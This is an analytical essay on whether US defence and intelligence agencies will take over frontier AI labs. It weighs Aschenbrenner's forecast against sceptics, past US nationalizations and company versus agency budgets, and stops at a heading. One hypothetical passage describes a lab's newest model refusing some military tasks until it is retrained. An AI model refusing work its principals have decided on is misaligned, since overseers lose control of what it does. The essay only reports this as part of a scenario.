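# Arguments that security agencies will not take over frontier AI

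## What a takeover would mean and who doubts it

Private companies, most of them American, build the most capable AI models. Some forecasters argue that as these models come to matter for war and espionage, US defence and intelligence agencies will take charge of the work, much as the Army took charge of atomic research in the 1940s. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this forecast in June 2024. In *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the intellectual work people do.) The leading labs would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge into the project, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

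He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would upend the military balance, so a lead of a few months could decide a conflict. He says a private company could not stop Chinese intelligence from stealing such a system, because that would take vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection on a scale only a state can provide. He thinks this alone makes a government project necessary. He also thinks no chief executive should have sole command of something comparable to a weapon of mass destruction. Somebody will have to decide, fast and on ambiguous data, whether to delay a training run for safety's sake while a rival catches up. He would rather leave that to a government chain of command than to startups racing one another, though he admits he is not confident the government would be competent. Only a government, in his view, can hold an alliance together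 and enforce non-proliferation abroad. To show that a usually slow Washington can move quickly, he points to the spring of 2020, when within weeks it went from near-indifference about Covid to spending more than a tenth of GDP. He calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that he thinks a takeover will happen whether anyone likes it or not.

Whether he is right depends a good deal on what would count as a takeover, so some terms need defining. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building them. The security agencies are the defence and intelligence bodies, in the United States chiefly the Pentagon (also called the Department of War) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect government networks. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models, mostly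 specialized chips in data centres. An open-weight model is one that anyone can run on suitable hardware by downloading its parameters, the numbers set during training. With a closed model, the developer keeps the parameters and sells access.

### Four degrees of control

People usually call what Aschenbrenner predicts "nationalization", but the word is a poor fit. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in the Cairo Review, puts formal seizure of a company at the far end of a long continuum. It matters more who has custody of a model, who may release it and who has the final say over its use. The continuum can be divided into four degrees: access, gatekeeping, direction and operation.

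Access means that an agency can test and use models. The clearest example is *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2. It requires officials to build a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the NSA director decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can then give the government early access through what The Cairo Review describes as a voluntary 30-day channel. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) that the order's section on frontier models expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

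Gatekeeping is the power to delay, block or withdraw a release. Ten days after the order, the government told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those on the company's own staff, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government lifted the restriction once the company had agreed to conditions. The letter setting those conditions came from the Commerce Secretary, whose department is not a security agency.

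Under direction, officials decide what a company builds and for whom, while its own managers keep running it. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) describes a hypothetical case set in late 2029, in which US intelligence learns that China is building swarms of AI-controlled attack drones. The US government responds by requiring the labs to devote substantial resources to military AI and by putting its own people on their boards. One obvious tool would be the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make firms prioritize government orders.

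Operation means that the agency runs development itself. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) studies the case in which Washington gathers all AGI development into a single project under its direct control, and cites a congressional commission that urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024. A state lab that merely competed with OpenAI would not be a centralized project in this sense. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists an independent government project among the possible forms, along with nationalizing developers and forming a public-private partnership, but adds that a successful independent project would probably have to absorb friendly rivals and block other unauthorized work.

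A takeover means that a security agency directs or operates frontier AI development. Access and gatekeeping fall short of that, even if the companies dislike them. Gatekeeping can be hard to distinguish from direction, because an agency that can hold up every release can also require changes before approving it, and if it does that often enough, it is choosing what gets built.

### Why ownership is a separate question

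Those definitions don't depend on who owns the shares. A government can own much of a company's stock without having much control over it. In October 2026 President Trump announced that taxpayers would receive 40 percent of a new shipyard business set up by the defence firm Anduril. Herbst (2026), in *The Charter*, looked for a term sheet but found none, and could not tell whether the stake came with any say in what the company does.

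A golden share, by contrast, gives the state a veto over major decisions without a majority of the stock. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, recounts that the Trump administration used one in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The June order to Anthropic did not depend on the government owning any shares.

Aschenbrenner writes that his project "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization", though it might. It could rely on contracts like the Pentagon's with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, or on a joint venture between the cloud companies, the AI labs and the government. In a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, he observes that private firms make components for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one, so his project would give private firms an unusually large role for a weapon of that class.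 His forecast is therefore harder to refute than some of his critics allow, because it could still come true if Washington never bought out Google or Nvidia.

Much of the talk in 2026 about nationalizing AI had nothing to do with security agencies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies. Trump was also weighing public stakes, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026). In August, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argued for state ownership in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, on the ground that the models could then serve democratic values instead of corporate profit. The government could adopt any of these plans in full while the Pentagon remained a customer, as before.

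### What each sceptic denies

Tabarrok (2024) replied to Aschenbrenner within weeks in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*. Tabarrok accepts Aschenbrenner's major premises, including the huge growth in spending and compute, but disputes what follows from them, arguing that armies also depend on electricity, which never got a Manhattan Project. Taken literally, the title leaves open that such a project for AI is more likely than not.

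Cheng and Katzke distinguish total nationalization, in which the state takes full ownership and control, from what they call soft nationalization, in which government control grows through many separate policies while the firms stay private. They think total nationalization is unlikely for three reasons. Officials would fear losing the American lead, the companies would be expensive to take over (when they wrote, Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and Nvidia $3 trillion), and the government could probably get what it wanted with much less trouble. But they concede that taking over only the AI labs is "more plausible" than taking over whole corporations, and OpenAI and Anthropic are not divisions of a larger corporation, so the financial argument is weaker than it looks.

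They do expect the soft kind, and they list thirteen sets of measures, each running from mild to severe. Oversight might range from monitoring tools to permanent government liaisons inside the labs, modeled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Management might range from an advisory role to full control of the board, and joint work from a one-off contract to a compulsory merger of lab teams into a federal agency. Washington would adopt more of these measures as its security worries grew, with total nationalization as a last resort.

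So Cheng and Katzke are only partly sceptics, and a reader could accept everything in *Soft Nationalization* and still expect a takeover. Controlling a company's board would count as directing it, and merging it into a federal agency would count as operating it, at least where a security agency is in charge. The breadth of the term "soft nationalization" drew objections at once. One commenter pointed out that ordinary contracts and some forms of oversight did not deserve the name, and the reply conceded that it was not the best name for many of the single measures. Thierer has since added to the confusion by using the term more narrowly, for government equity stakes and profit-sharing deals.

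The economist Tyler Cowen opposes nationalization in "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", a March 2026 column in The Free Press. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he argues that nationalizing would hand the lead to America's competitors, because governments are bad at advanced software and cannot pay for the talent. His argument concerns the effects of a takeover and leaves open whether one will happen. Cowen's blog post *The AI arms race* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) excerpts the column's closing passage, which recommends acceleration, capitalism, "a prudent technocratic approach to military procurement" and some old-fashioned suspicion of the US government. He then asks readers whether they think the country can manage this, but does not forecast that it will.

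Thierer is more plainly an advocate. In a June 2026 piece for the R Street Institute, he opposes both full government ownership of AI companies and equity stakes in them, because he thinks politics would crowd out competition and officials would use their hold over the companies to control speech. He doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. If anything, his alarm counts slightly against the sceptical forecast, because people seldom campaign against things they consider impossible, and he was responding to reports that senior officials had already held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares.

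### "Should not", "cannot" and "will not"

Much of the apparent scepticism about a takeover is advice about what governments should do. Cowen and Thierer offer such advice, as do former Google chief Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, who warn that treating AI like the Manhattan Project could backfire, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. All of them may be right about the policy, but governments often adopt bad policies, so advice is evidence for a forecast only if the people who decide are likely to take it. Cheng and Katzke address this by predicting that American policymakers would themselves see nationalization as a threat to the country's lead. That claim about officials' beliefs can be checked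 against what they write and do, though a bad enough scare could change those beliefs.

The claim that security agencies cannot take over frontier AI is stronger than the claim that they will not, and it tends to weaken under scrutiny. In *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI*, an article for The Atlantic, Wong and Shroff raise constitutional hurdles, including the duty to compensate companies for seized property. But the state can still take the property if it pays. Ordering companies to serve the Pentagon first, without changing who owns them, would presumably cost far less. The Cairo Review lists liability, intellectual property and antitrust as further obstacles to a direct takeover, but says that none of them would prevent a regime resembling the defence industry, with private owners, security clearances, classified work and government priority in a crisis.

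None of these writers clearly makes the forecast at issue, that no security agency will direct or operate frontier AI. Tabarrok says a takeover is not inevitable, Cheng and Katzke say it will not take the form of total nationalization, and Cowen and Thierer say it would be a mistake. The essay *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* dismisses nationalizing the labs as too clumsy, then turns to other ways a government could gain control. The case for the forecast therefore has to be built from separate arguments, of which there are six main ones.

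1. Companies spend so much on chips and data centres that no security agency could match them from its own budget.
2. The AI industry has enough money and influence in Washington to stop a takeover, or to make one very costly for the politicians behind it.
3. The agencies lack the people to run a frontier lab and cannot pay enough to hire them.
4. Federal policy since January 2025 has leaned towards deregulation, and a takeover would turn it upside down.
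5. The chips, data centres and staff behind frontier AI are spread across many countries, beyond the reach of any one government.
6. Open-weight models catch up quickly enough that seizing a few American labs would not secure the technology.

The arguments from money, staff and supply chains are about whether agencies are able to take over frontier AI. Those from lobbying and deregulation are about political will, which an election or a catastrophe can change in weeks. The argument from open-weight models is about motive, since agencies would have little reason to seize something that everyone else will soon have. The arguments also apply unequally to the two forms of takeover. For example, an agency with too few engineers to run a lab could still give orders to people who can.

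### What would prove the sceptics wrong

The sceptical forecast is wrong if, by the end of 2028, a US security agency directs or operates the main line of model development at even one leading developer. Aschenbrenner predicts that the leading labs will also merge, so both sides would be wrong if an agency took over one lab without a merger. He also describes most of the visible signs of a takeover: core researchers working at a secure government site, labs joined in a national effort, and Congress providing trillions of dollars for a giant computing cluster. A binding order that told a company which model to train next, and for whom, would also count. Treasury purchases of shares, another Commerce Department restriction, and the NSA's use of Anthropic's models against foreign networks would not.

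It is harder to judge whether a contract amounts to a takeover. One workable test is whether the company could turn the agency down and still train and sell its next model. Boeing has this kind of independence. *Situational Awareness* points out that it can sell stealth fighters only to the government but is free to develop and sell civilian jets. An AI lab that built military versions for the Pentagon on those terms, and kept its main research for the market, would not have been taken over, but a lab would have been if a joint venture absorbed all its research. The mildest version of Aschenbrenner's project therefore comes close to what several of his critics expect, and the disagreement is over who controls the main research effort.

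As of December 2026, it is too early to judge his forecast. The period it covers has two years left, and he expected the government to act late. He notes that Washington set up a uranium committee after Einstein's letter of 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000, and the full effort began only in December 1941. Anyone who had predicted a large government project in 1939 would have seemed wrong for two years. Secrecy also makes the forecast harder to judge, since the Manhattan Project was hidden even from the Vice President. An AI project would be harder to hide, because several hundred well-known researchers would have to disappear from public view and the trillion-dollar cluster would need a great deal of electricity.

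## What theory and past technologies suggest

Aschenbrenner's model for a government AI project is the atomic bomb. Tabarrok thinks the bomb is an outlier. Steel, explosives, computers and the internet all matter to armed forces, but the US government buys them as a customer, and often not the largest one.

1. Governments take over a technology when it amounts to a single secret product that works as a weapon straight out of the box, like a nuclear bomb.
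2. They buy a technology that goes into thousands of products, because the secrets worth keeping lie in the last few stages of production. Jet engines and electricity are no secret, but nobody can build a B-2 bomber without its blueprints and the engineers who understand them.
3. AI models are inputs. A model needs tools, data and a good deal of context before it can do any particular military job.
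4. A state can therefore keep its military edge by guarding those last stages, while private firms go on owning the models, chips and data centres.

The internet is a less clear example. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Tabarrok's post pointed out that it began as a network funded by the Pentagon's research agency. But universities did most of the work and nobody moved it to a secret site, so the Pentagon funded the network without taking it over.

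The argument depends mostly on the claim that models are inputs, which Tabarrok supported with Aschenbrenner's own figures. On SWE-bench, a test made of real programming problems, OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about 2 percent of the tasks by itself and 14 to 23 percent inside Devin, a coding agent that adds software around a model. Devin's makers had a distinctive product without owning a model. An army could presumably do the same by adding its secret data to a model that anyone can rent.

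Those figures date from 2024, and this step in the argument is weaker now. Anthropic says its Mythos model outdoes people at some hacking tasks, and according to The Cairo Review, the company gave it only to selected organizations. A model like that needs much less work before it can be used as a weapon. The argument's conclusion has held up better, since the NSA reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks without running Anthropic.

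### Whether a state could run a frontier lab

Cowen questions the state's ability to develop frontier AI. According to TBPN Digest's summary of his column, governments built the atomic bomb through top-down control, but private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state has far more say over business. He thinks switching to bureaucratic procurement would destroy the companies that made this progress.

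China is a good place to test this, because Beijing faces fewer legal obstacles than Washington. The Cairo Review lists several ways Beijing can influence AI labs, including party channels, compulsory registration of models and the allocation of computing power. But it expects Beijing to steer private labs rather than absorb them, because a nationalized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. This supports Cowen's position on who will operate the labs. It gives much less support to the sceptics' position on who will direct them, since a state that steers its labs closely enough is directing them.

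jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that labs have no fixed recipe for a better model and that experiments often succeed or fail for reasons nobody can explain. What a handful of people know can separate a leading lab from a middling one, and those people can leave whenever they like because California lacks non-compete agreements. Meta offered researchers from rival labs pay packages in the dozens of millions of dollars and still had not caught up when the essay appeared in 2026, so the Pentagon will have trouble requisitioning a frontier team.

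The essay then describes a hypothetical dispute in which the government prevails over Anthropic at every stage. Officials first get an existing model on their own terms, then the newest one. The newest model refuses some military tasks, so officials make the company retrain it. Employees stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves. A few senior alignment researchers (who work on making models behave as intended) resign, and research teams have to reorganize to cover their work. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

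This is a good argument against a takeover, but weak evidence that none will happen. jhallard assumes throughout that a determined government will get its way, and officials might not see the harm until after the takeover. The story also involves one reluctant company with rivals ready to overtake it. In Aschenbrenner's version the leading American labs all merge, so they would lose ground to foreign labs and open-weight models instead, and that loss might take longer to notice.

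### Whether fear of seizure would stop the money

Building AGI takes enormous private investment. In *Three Notes on ‘Situational Awareness’*, Leicht argues that Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government takeover therefore undermines itself. Investors who believe it will expect foreign spying and sabotage as AGI gets close, followed by a government that takes control and leaves them little of the profit. If so, he asks, "then why try to build it at all?" Companies might settle for models that can compete without alarming the government. They might also conceal their progress, or save up computing power and skip a generation of models so that the government reacts too late.

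The strength of the deterrent depends on how much compensation owners expect. Suppose a lab that succeeds will be worth V, the chance of seizure is q, and the government pays a fraction c of the value if it seizes the lab. The investors' expected payoff is then V × (1 − q(1 − c)). If the chance of seizure is 50%, their expected loss is half of V with no compensation and zero with full compensation. Even an expected loss of half might not deter people who think AGI will repay its cost many times over.

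The constitutional duty to pay for seized property is relevant to c. In Marginal Revolution's *The history of American corporate nationalization* (2025), Cowen argues that this duty makes nationalization expensive for the government. He adds that the railroads and the Bell telephone company grew large before the federal government did, so the states learned to regulate them and Washington never got into the habit of owning them. But his point about cost is in tension with Leicht's. If the government must pay full value, investors have little to fear from seizure, and if they expect very little compensation, seizure is cheap.

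Actual compensation for government takeovers has varied a lot. The best collection of cases is *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009*, by Hanna, who says he is sympathetic to public ownership. When President Wilson took over the railroads in 1917, their owners received their average operating income for the three years to June 1917, which most of them thought fair or even generous. The gunmaker Smith & Wesson, seized in 1918, got 30 percent of what it claimed. The railroad formula would pay nothing to an AI lab that has never made a profit.

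So far, the threat of nationalization has not visibly deterred private investment in AI. Spending climbed steeply in the two years between Aschenbrenner's essays and June 2026, when Fortune (2026) quoted Alex Karp, head of the defence software firm Palantir, on his warnings to other technology executives: "I've been telling them for six months we're going to be nationalized." Investors may not believe the warnings, or they may expect compensation if their companies are nationalized.

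If investors did stop funding a lab, the government could easily end up taking it over. Leicht himself lists a government project among the possible outcomes. In jhallard's scenario, the mere threat of seizure scares off investors, the lab cannot meet its commitments to buy computing power, and the government rescues it in return for board seats. The state ownership that Schneier and Sanders propose would begin with the same kind of failure. The US government has rescued failing companies this way before. Hanna recounts that in 1984 federal regulators took 80 percent of Continental Illinois, the country's seventh-largest bank, and replaced its board and top management.

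Leicht's stronger objection is about timing. Aschenbrenner expects less than a year between AGI and superintelligence, and he expects Washington to act late, after a shock. The shock would have to come before the final sprint, to leave time to organize a project, but late enough to convince everyone. Leicht doubts that early AGI would do anything frightening enough. Mythos prompted the June executive order without any catastrophe, which suggests that the window is wider than he thought, although the order addressed only access.

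### Six American cases

Either side can easily find a past technology that supports its view, so the cases need a selection rule. All six in the table are American, involve a technology or industry that officials treated as vital to war or intelligence, and are old enough to show how state control ended, if it did. Three of them, the railroads, radio and the atomic bomb, count against the sceptics.

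| Case | Who owned it | Who directed it | How long state control lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917–1920 | Private companies throughout | A civilian federal administration | 26 months | An act of Congress |
| Radio, 1917–1919 | Private firms, then in large part the Navy | The Navy | More than two years | Congress refused to make it permanent |
| Atomic bomb, from 1942 | The federal government | The Army, then a civilian commission from 1947 | It continues for weapons | A 1954 law let private firms own civilian reactors |
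| Steel mills, 1952 | Private companies throughout | The Commerce Secretary | Eight weeks | The Supreme Court |
| Electricity, 1880s to 1945 | Mostly private utilities | The utilities, with some wartime rationing | Brief seizures of single utilities | Labour disputes ended |
| Strong encryption, 1990s | Companies and individual programmers | Its developers, with export licensing | Until 2000 for most export controls | Foreign supply, industry pressure and court cases |

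Radio is the hardest case for Tabarrok's argument, because the Navy took it over even though it was a young communications technology with many uses. The Radio Act of 1912 let the president do this in wartime, and Wilson used the power on the day the Senate ratified the declaration of war on Germany. Hanna writes that the Navy took over about 50 commercial stations and closed all the others, along with every amateur operator. In 1918 it bought patents and equipment from the Federal Telegraph and American Marconi companies. Bills to make the Navy's control permanent failed, partly because the Army and other branches of government wanted radio for themselves. The Navy still refused to return the industry to its former owners, who had foreign connections, and passed it to a new company, RCA, with close ties to General Electric.

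The railroads were an even more general input, and they made up about a twelfth of the American economy. The private companies were in financial trouble and coordinating badly, some refused to work with the government's Railway War Board, and a strike was looming. President Wilson took over the railroads using powers from a 1916 army funding law, and Congress approved the takeover a few months later. After World War I, the railroad unions backed a plan for permanent public ownership, but business groups fought it and Congress rejected it. This case falls just short of the definition of takeover used for AI, because the officials in charge were not from a security agency. In 1950, however, President Truman put 195 railroads under the Army's control to prevent a strike, and they remained there until 1952.

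Tabarrok uses electricity as an example, and most of the detailed evidence supports him. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) studied how armed forces adopted it up to the end of the First World War. The US Army paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month when a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. It wired its coastal forts for direct current, then switched to alternating current because commercial utilities had. The Russian military funded research, trained scientists and subsidized manufacturers, but without a strong civilian industry to draw on, it fell far behind Britain in electrical equipment. The gap was smaller in submarines, which needed a much narrower set of skills. Russia's experience fits Cowen's view that orders and money cannot replace an industry. The article is about which militaries benefit from a technology, so it bears only indirectly on who will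 control one. Dafoe worked at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, when it appeared.

Even with electricity, Tabarrok's best example, the government was more than a customer. During the First World War, the War Industries Board restricted civilian use of electricity in key industrial centres. The War Department seized the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power in 1944 and a Cleveland electric company in 1945, according to Hanna's list of Second World War takeovers. Ding and Dafoe count wireless telegraphy, which the Navy took over, among the main military uses of electricity. Senior naval officers had resisted radio for years because they thought it threatened their authority aboard ship, so an agency that shows little interest in a technology can change its mind quickly.

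The Second World War is the most disputed case. The Alexander Hamilton Society points out that Roosevelt won the production race without nationalizing Detroit's factories or sending the Army to seize General Motors. But Hanna lists more than 60 wartime takeovers, including that of the aircraft maker North American Aviation, and cites a government study that put the rate at about one plant a week by mid-1945. Most were attempts to end labour disputes, and they often changed very little. When Roosevelt took over the railroads for 19 days in the winter of 1943–44, the Army made the railroads' presidents colonels and put them in charge of regions. Takeovers meant to keep factories making the same things are poor evidence that the Pentagon could decide what an AI lab should invent.

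Sceptics' favourite legal precedent is the steel seizure case of 1952, but it restricts the government less than it appears to. In April, Truman seized the mills without authority from Congress to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. According to Hanna, only two of the six justices in the majority held that the president always needs Congress's approval to seize property. The other four thought he might act alone in some emergencies, though not this one. The mills went back to their owners, and Truman then considered trying again under a military draft law that Congress had passed. The ruling would therefore hinder a president acting alone, but a Congress willing to spend trillions on a national AI project could also authorize the takeover.

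The Manhattan Project set no precedent for taking over companies, because there was no atomic bomb industry to take over. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) describes it as a new state programme for this reason. Private firms still did much of the work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford under the Army's direction, in return for its costs and a fee of one dollar. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* says companies were also essential to uranium enrichment, but the government planned and scheduled everything. A modern project could divide the work the same way. This weakens the argument that agencies lack the capacity to take over frontier AI, since the Army did not have to know how to run a chemical plant.

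Civil service rules also don't have to be an obstacle. When the War Department seized Smith & Wesson, it ran the factory through a federally owned corporation and limited the company's profit to one dollar. A government historian whom Hanna quotes called it a "dummy corporation", set up partly to keep the workers from coming under civil service restrictions. The government's wider record of running businesses competently is mixed. The Post Office ran the telephone network badly in 1918 and 1919 and provoked a strike. But the American subsidiaries of German and Japanese firms that the government seized in the 1940s, several of them chemical and drug companies, mostly did well by ordinary financial measures, although officials replaced the majority of the board at many of them. None of these businesses changed as fast as frontier AI does, so Cowen could reasonably reply that running them took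 a different skill.

Encryption in the 1990s resembles AI most closely in being software that anyone can copy. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. The NSA advised on licence applications, and the versions sold abroad usually had keys short enough for a well-equipped agency to break. In 1993 the White House tried to go further with the Clipper chip, an NSA-designed device that would scramble telephone calls while the government held a copy of the keys. Few private customers wanted it, and in 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed how users could evade the key-holding scheme. PGP, a free encryption program by Phil Zimmermann, had already spread around the world. American software firms complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of the controls on ordinary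 commercial products.

With encryption, a security agency had real power over sales abroad, tried to shape the product, and failed. Sceptics of a takeover can fairly cite this case as evidence, but the comparison has an obvious weakness. One capable programmer could write good encryption on a home computer, while training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialized chips, which the government can find and count.

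### How far the cases reach

The cases disprove the claim that the American government never carries out takeovers, but they are not enough to estimate the probability that it will take over AI. Hanna set out to collect takeovers, so his history leaves out the technologies that nobody tried to seize, and a takeover rate can't be calculated without them. Even the number of takeovers depends on how one counts. In 1943 the Interior Department took control of about 3,300 coal mines, which could count as 3,300 cases or as one.

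Wilson took over the railroads and radio during one world war and the bomb project began during another, but the encryption case did not involve a war. With so few cases, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the technology and how much from the war. The cases do suggest amending Tabarrok's rule to say that the US government has taken over general-purpose industries in wartime and later returned them, whereas it kept the bomb in peacetime. Cowen can write that nationalization is alien to America while Hanna finds a "long and rich tradition" of it because Cowen is thinking of permanent state ownership, and most of Hanna's examples were temporary.

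This supports the sceptics' case less than it seems to, because even two years of government control, like the Navy's control of radio, would make their forecast wrong. AI is moving so fast that those two years might cover the period that matters most. A takeover may also not require a declared war. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the government replaced private airport security contractors with a federal agency, the TSA, which still does the job. Screening luggage takes far less expertise than training models, but the case shows that a single shock can lead to permanent federal operation.

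Public calls for a takeover are weaker evidence that one will happen. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Thierer writes that every major technological revolution eventually brings demands for political control. If he is right, the calls to nationalize AI in 2026 were to be expected whether or not a takeover was coming.

### Bomb or electricity

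Aschenbrenner's reply to these arguments is that AGI will be "more like nukes than the internet". He accepts that it will have civilian uses, but thinks they will hardly matter if it can decide a war. Nuclear technology had civilian uses too, and governments dealt with the weapon first. In *Situational Awareness* he expects private companies to develop civilian uses once the danger has passed, much as Boeing used what it learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner.

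A commenter on Tabarrok's post adds a reason to think AI resembles the bomb. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, and enrichment is a hard step that governments can watch and block. Electricity has no such step, but AI does, because training requires chips and giant computing clusters. The commenter, who worked at an AI startup, found that the extra software around a model was easy to build, since a few engineers there had made an effective version in a few months. If that is typical, Tabarrok is wrong about which part to keep secret. An army that guarded only the last stages of production would be protecting what its enemies can most easily reproduce, and it would need to protect the model itself.

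That is a strong objection to his second and third steps, but it doesn't show that a takeover would follow. A government can exploit a bottleneck in chips by restricting who may buy them, as the United States was already doing in 2024, and it can help a lab guard its models without choosing what the lab builds. Another commenter thought officials would get control more quietly, by offering labs help with network security in exchange for a place in the labs' discussions. Depending on how much influence this gave officials, it could mean anything from having access to a lab to directing its work.

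People have also misjudged the military effects of new technology before. Ding and Dafoe quote predictions from 1889 to 1911 that electricity would give armies shock engines, death rays and invisible currents to blow up an enemy's magazines. The inventor of the Gatling gun thought a powerful electrical weapon would bring world peace. Armed forces instead got searchlights, telephones, wireless and better control of naval guns, and took decades to adopt them. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to spread through armed forces in a similarly slow and uneven way, and they think most writers on the subject underestimate how long it will take. But the few physicists who warned of an atomic bomb in 1939 were right, though most of their colleagues doubted them.

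Nobody can reliably tell in advance whether AI will be a technology that decides wars or one more like electricity. That may not matter for forecasting a takeover, because officials will act on what they believe at the time. If they become convinced that AI is about to decide a war, they could take over the labs even if that belief is proved wrong years later.

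## Private spending and computing power against government budgets

Even if officials became convinced that AI was about to decide a war, they would still have to pay for any response. Sceptics see this as a serious obstacle, because a handful of companies now spend several times as much on data centres and chips as the US intelligence agencies spend on everything. Cheng and Katzke made a version of this argument in 2024, when the sums were much smaller.

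### What the companies spend

Capital expenditure is the money a company spends on things it will use for years. For the largest cloud companies, that now mostly means data centres and the chips inside them. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have told investors they will spend in 2026 and gets $720–740 billion. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) takes the top of each company's range, adds SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and gets $828 billion.

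| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google (Alphabet) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | More than $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| SpaceX | No figure | Up to $88 billion |

The four cloud companies' total has nearly tripled in two years (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*) and is still climbing. Several banks, including Bank of America, expect AI-related capital expenditure to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

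These totals are only a rough measure of AI spending, partly because they include other things. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business, and some of the rest presumably went to warehouses. SpaceX also spends money on rockets. The totals also omit some AI spending. Meta will lease data centres in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion to build, but it is putting up only a fifth of the money. OpenAI often buys its own chips and servers, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) points out, while Anthropic relies more on rented computers, many of which must already appear in the cloud companies' figures.

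Spending is also a fair proxy for computing power. About 65 percent of Google's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. An agency that wanted to catch up would therefore have to match several years of purchases and wait for delivery. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late with capacity it had ordered. Google had signed $924 billion of future purchase commitments by the end of September. An agency could use the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first, but doing so to build a rival lab would take chips from the American companies it was trying to keep ahead of China.

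### What the agencies have

The United States publishes total spending for two intelligence programs but keeps nearly all the details secret, including how much it spends on computers. The National Intelligence Program pays for all of the CIA and for the strategic work of agencies such as the NSA. The Military Intelligence Program covers needs specific to the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains this division and notes that some projects draw on both programs.

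For the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the administration asked for $81.9 billion for the national programme, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2026 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2025). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies.) The military programme received $30.9 billion, as reported in Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). The first calculation is then:

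- Both intelligence programmes: $81.9 billion + $30.9 billion = $112.8 billion
- Private capital expenditure divided by intelligence spending: $828 billion ÷ $112.8 billion ≈ 7.3

Five companies are spending about seven dollars on long-lived assets for every dollar the intelligence agencies get for all purposes. The ratio mixes a request with an appropriation and a calendar year with a fiscal year, but neither matters much. Congress gave the national programme $73.3 billion in the previous year, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025), and using that figure raises the ratio to 7.9. The ratio is still 4.1 under the assumptions most favourable to the agencies, which are to drop SpaceX, take the low end of every other company's forecast and count only servers and networking equipment, using Google's share of 65 percent.

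The gap is also growing quickly. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gives a request of $81.9 billion, the same as the year before. Meanwhile, Anthropic raised $119.5 billion in November 2026 from its stock market listing and an accompanying private share sale, more than both intelligence programmes get in a year.

The Pentagon's budget is much larger. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, about 30 percent more than the five companies' capital expenditure. Nearly all of that money is meant for other purposes. The committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $202.9 billion for the pay and benefits of service members and their families, $47.2 billion for extra munitions and $35.6 billion for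 air and missile defence.

A government AI project would most naturally draw on the federal research and development budget, which Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion. Amazon's capital expenditure alone is larger than that. The federal budget also has to cover medicine, space and energy as well as weapons, so the Pentagon's share is smaller, and the part of that share it spends on AI is smaller still.

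### A project on the scale of Apollo

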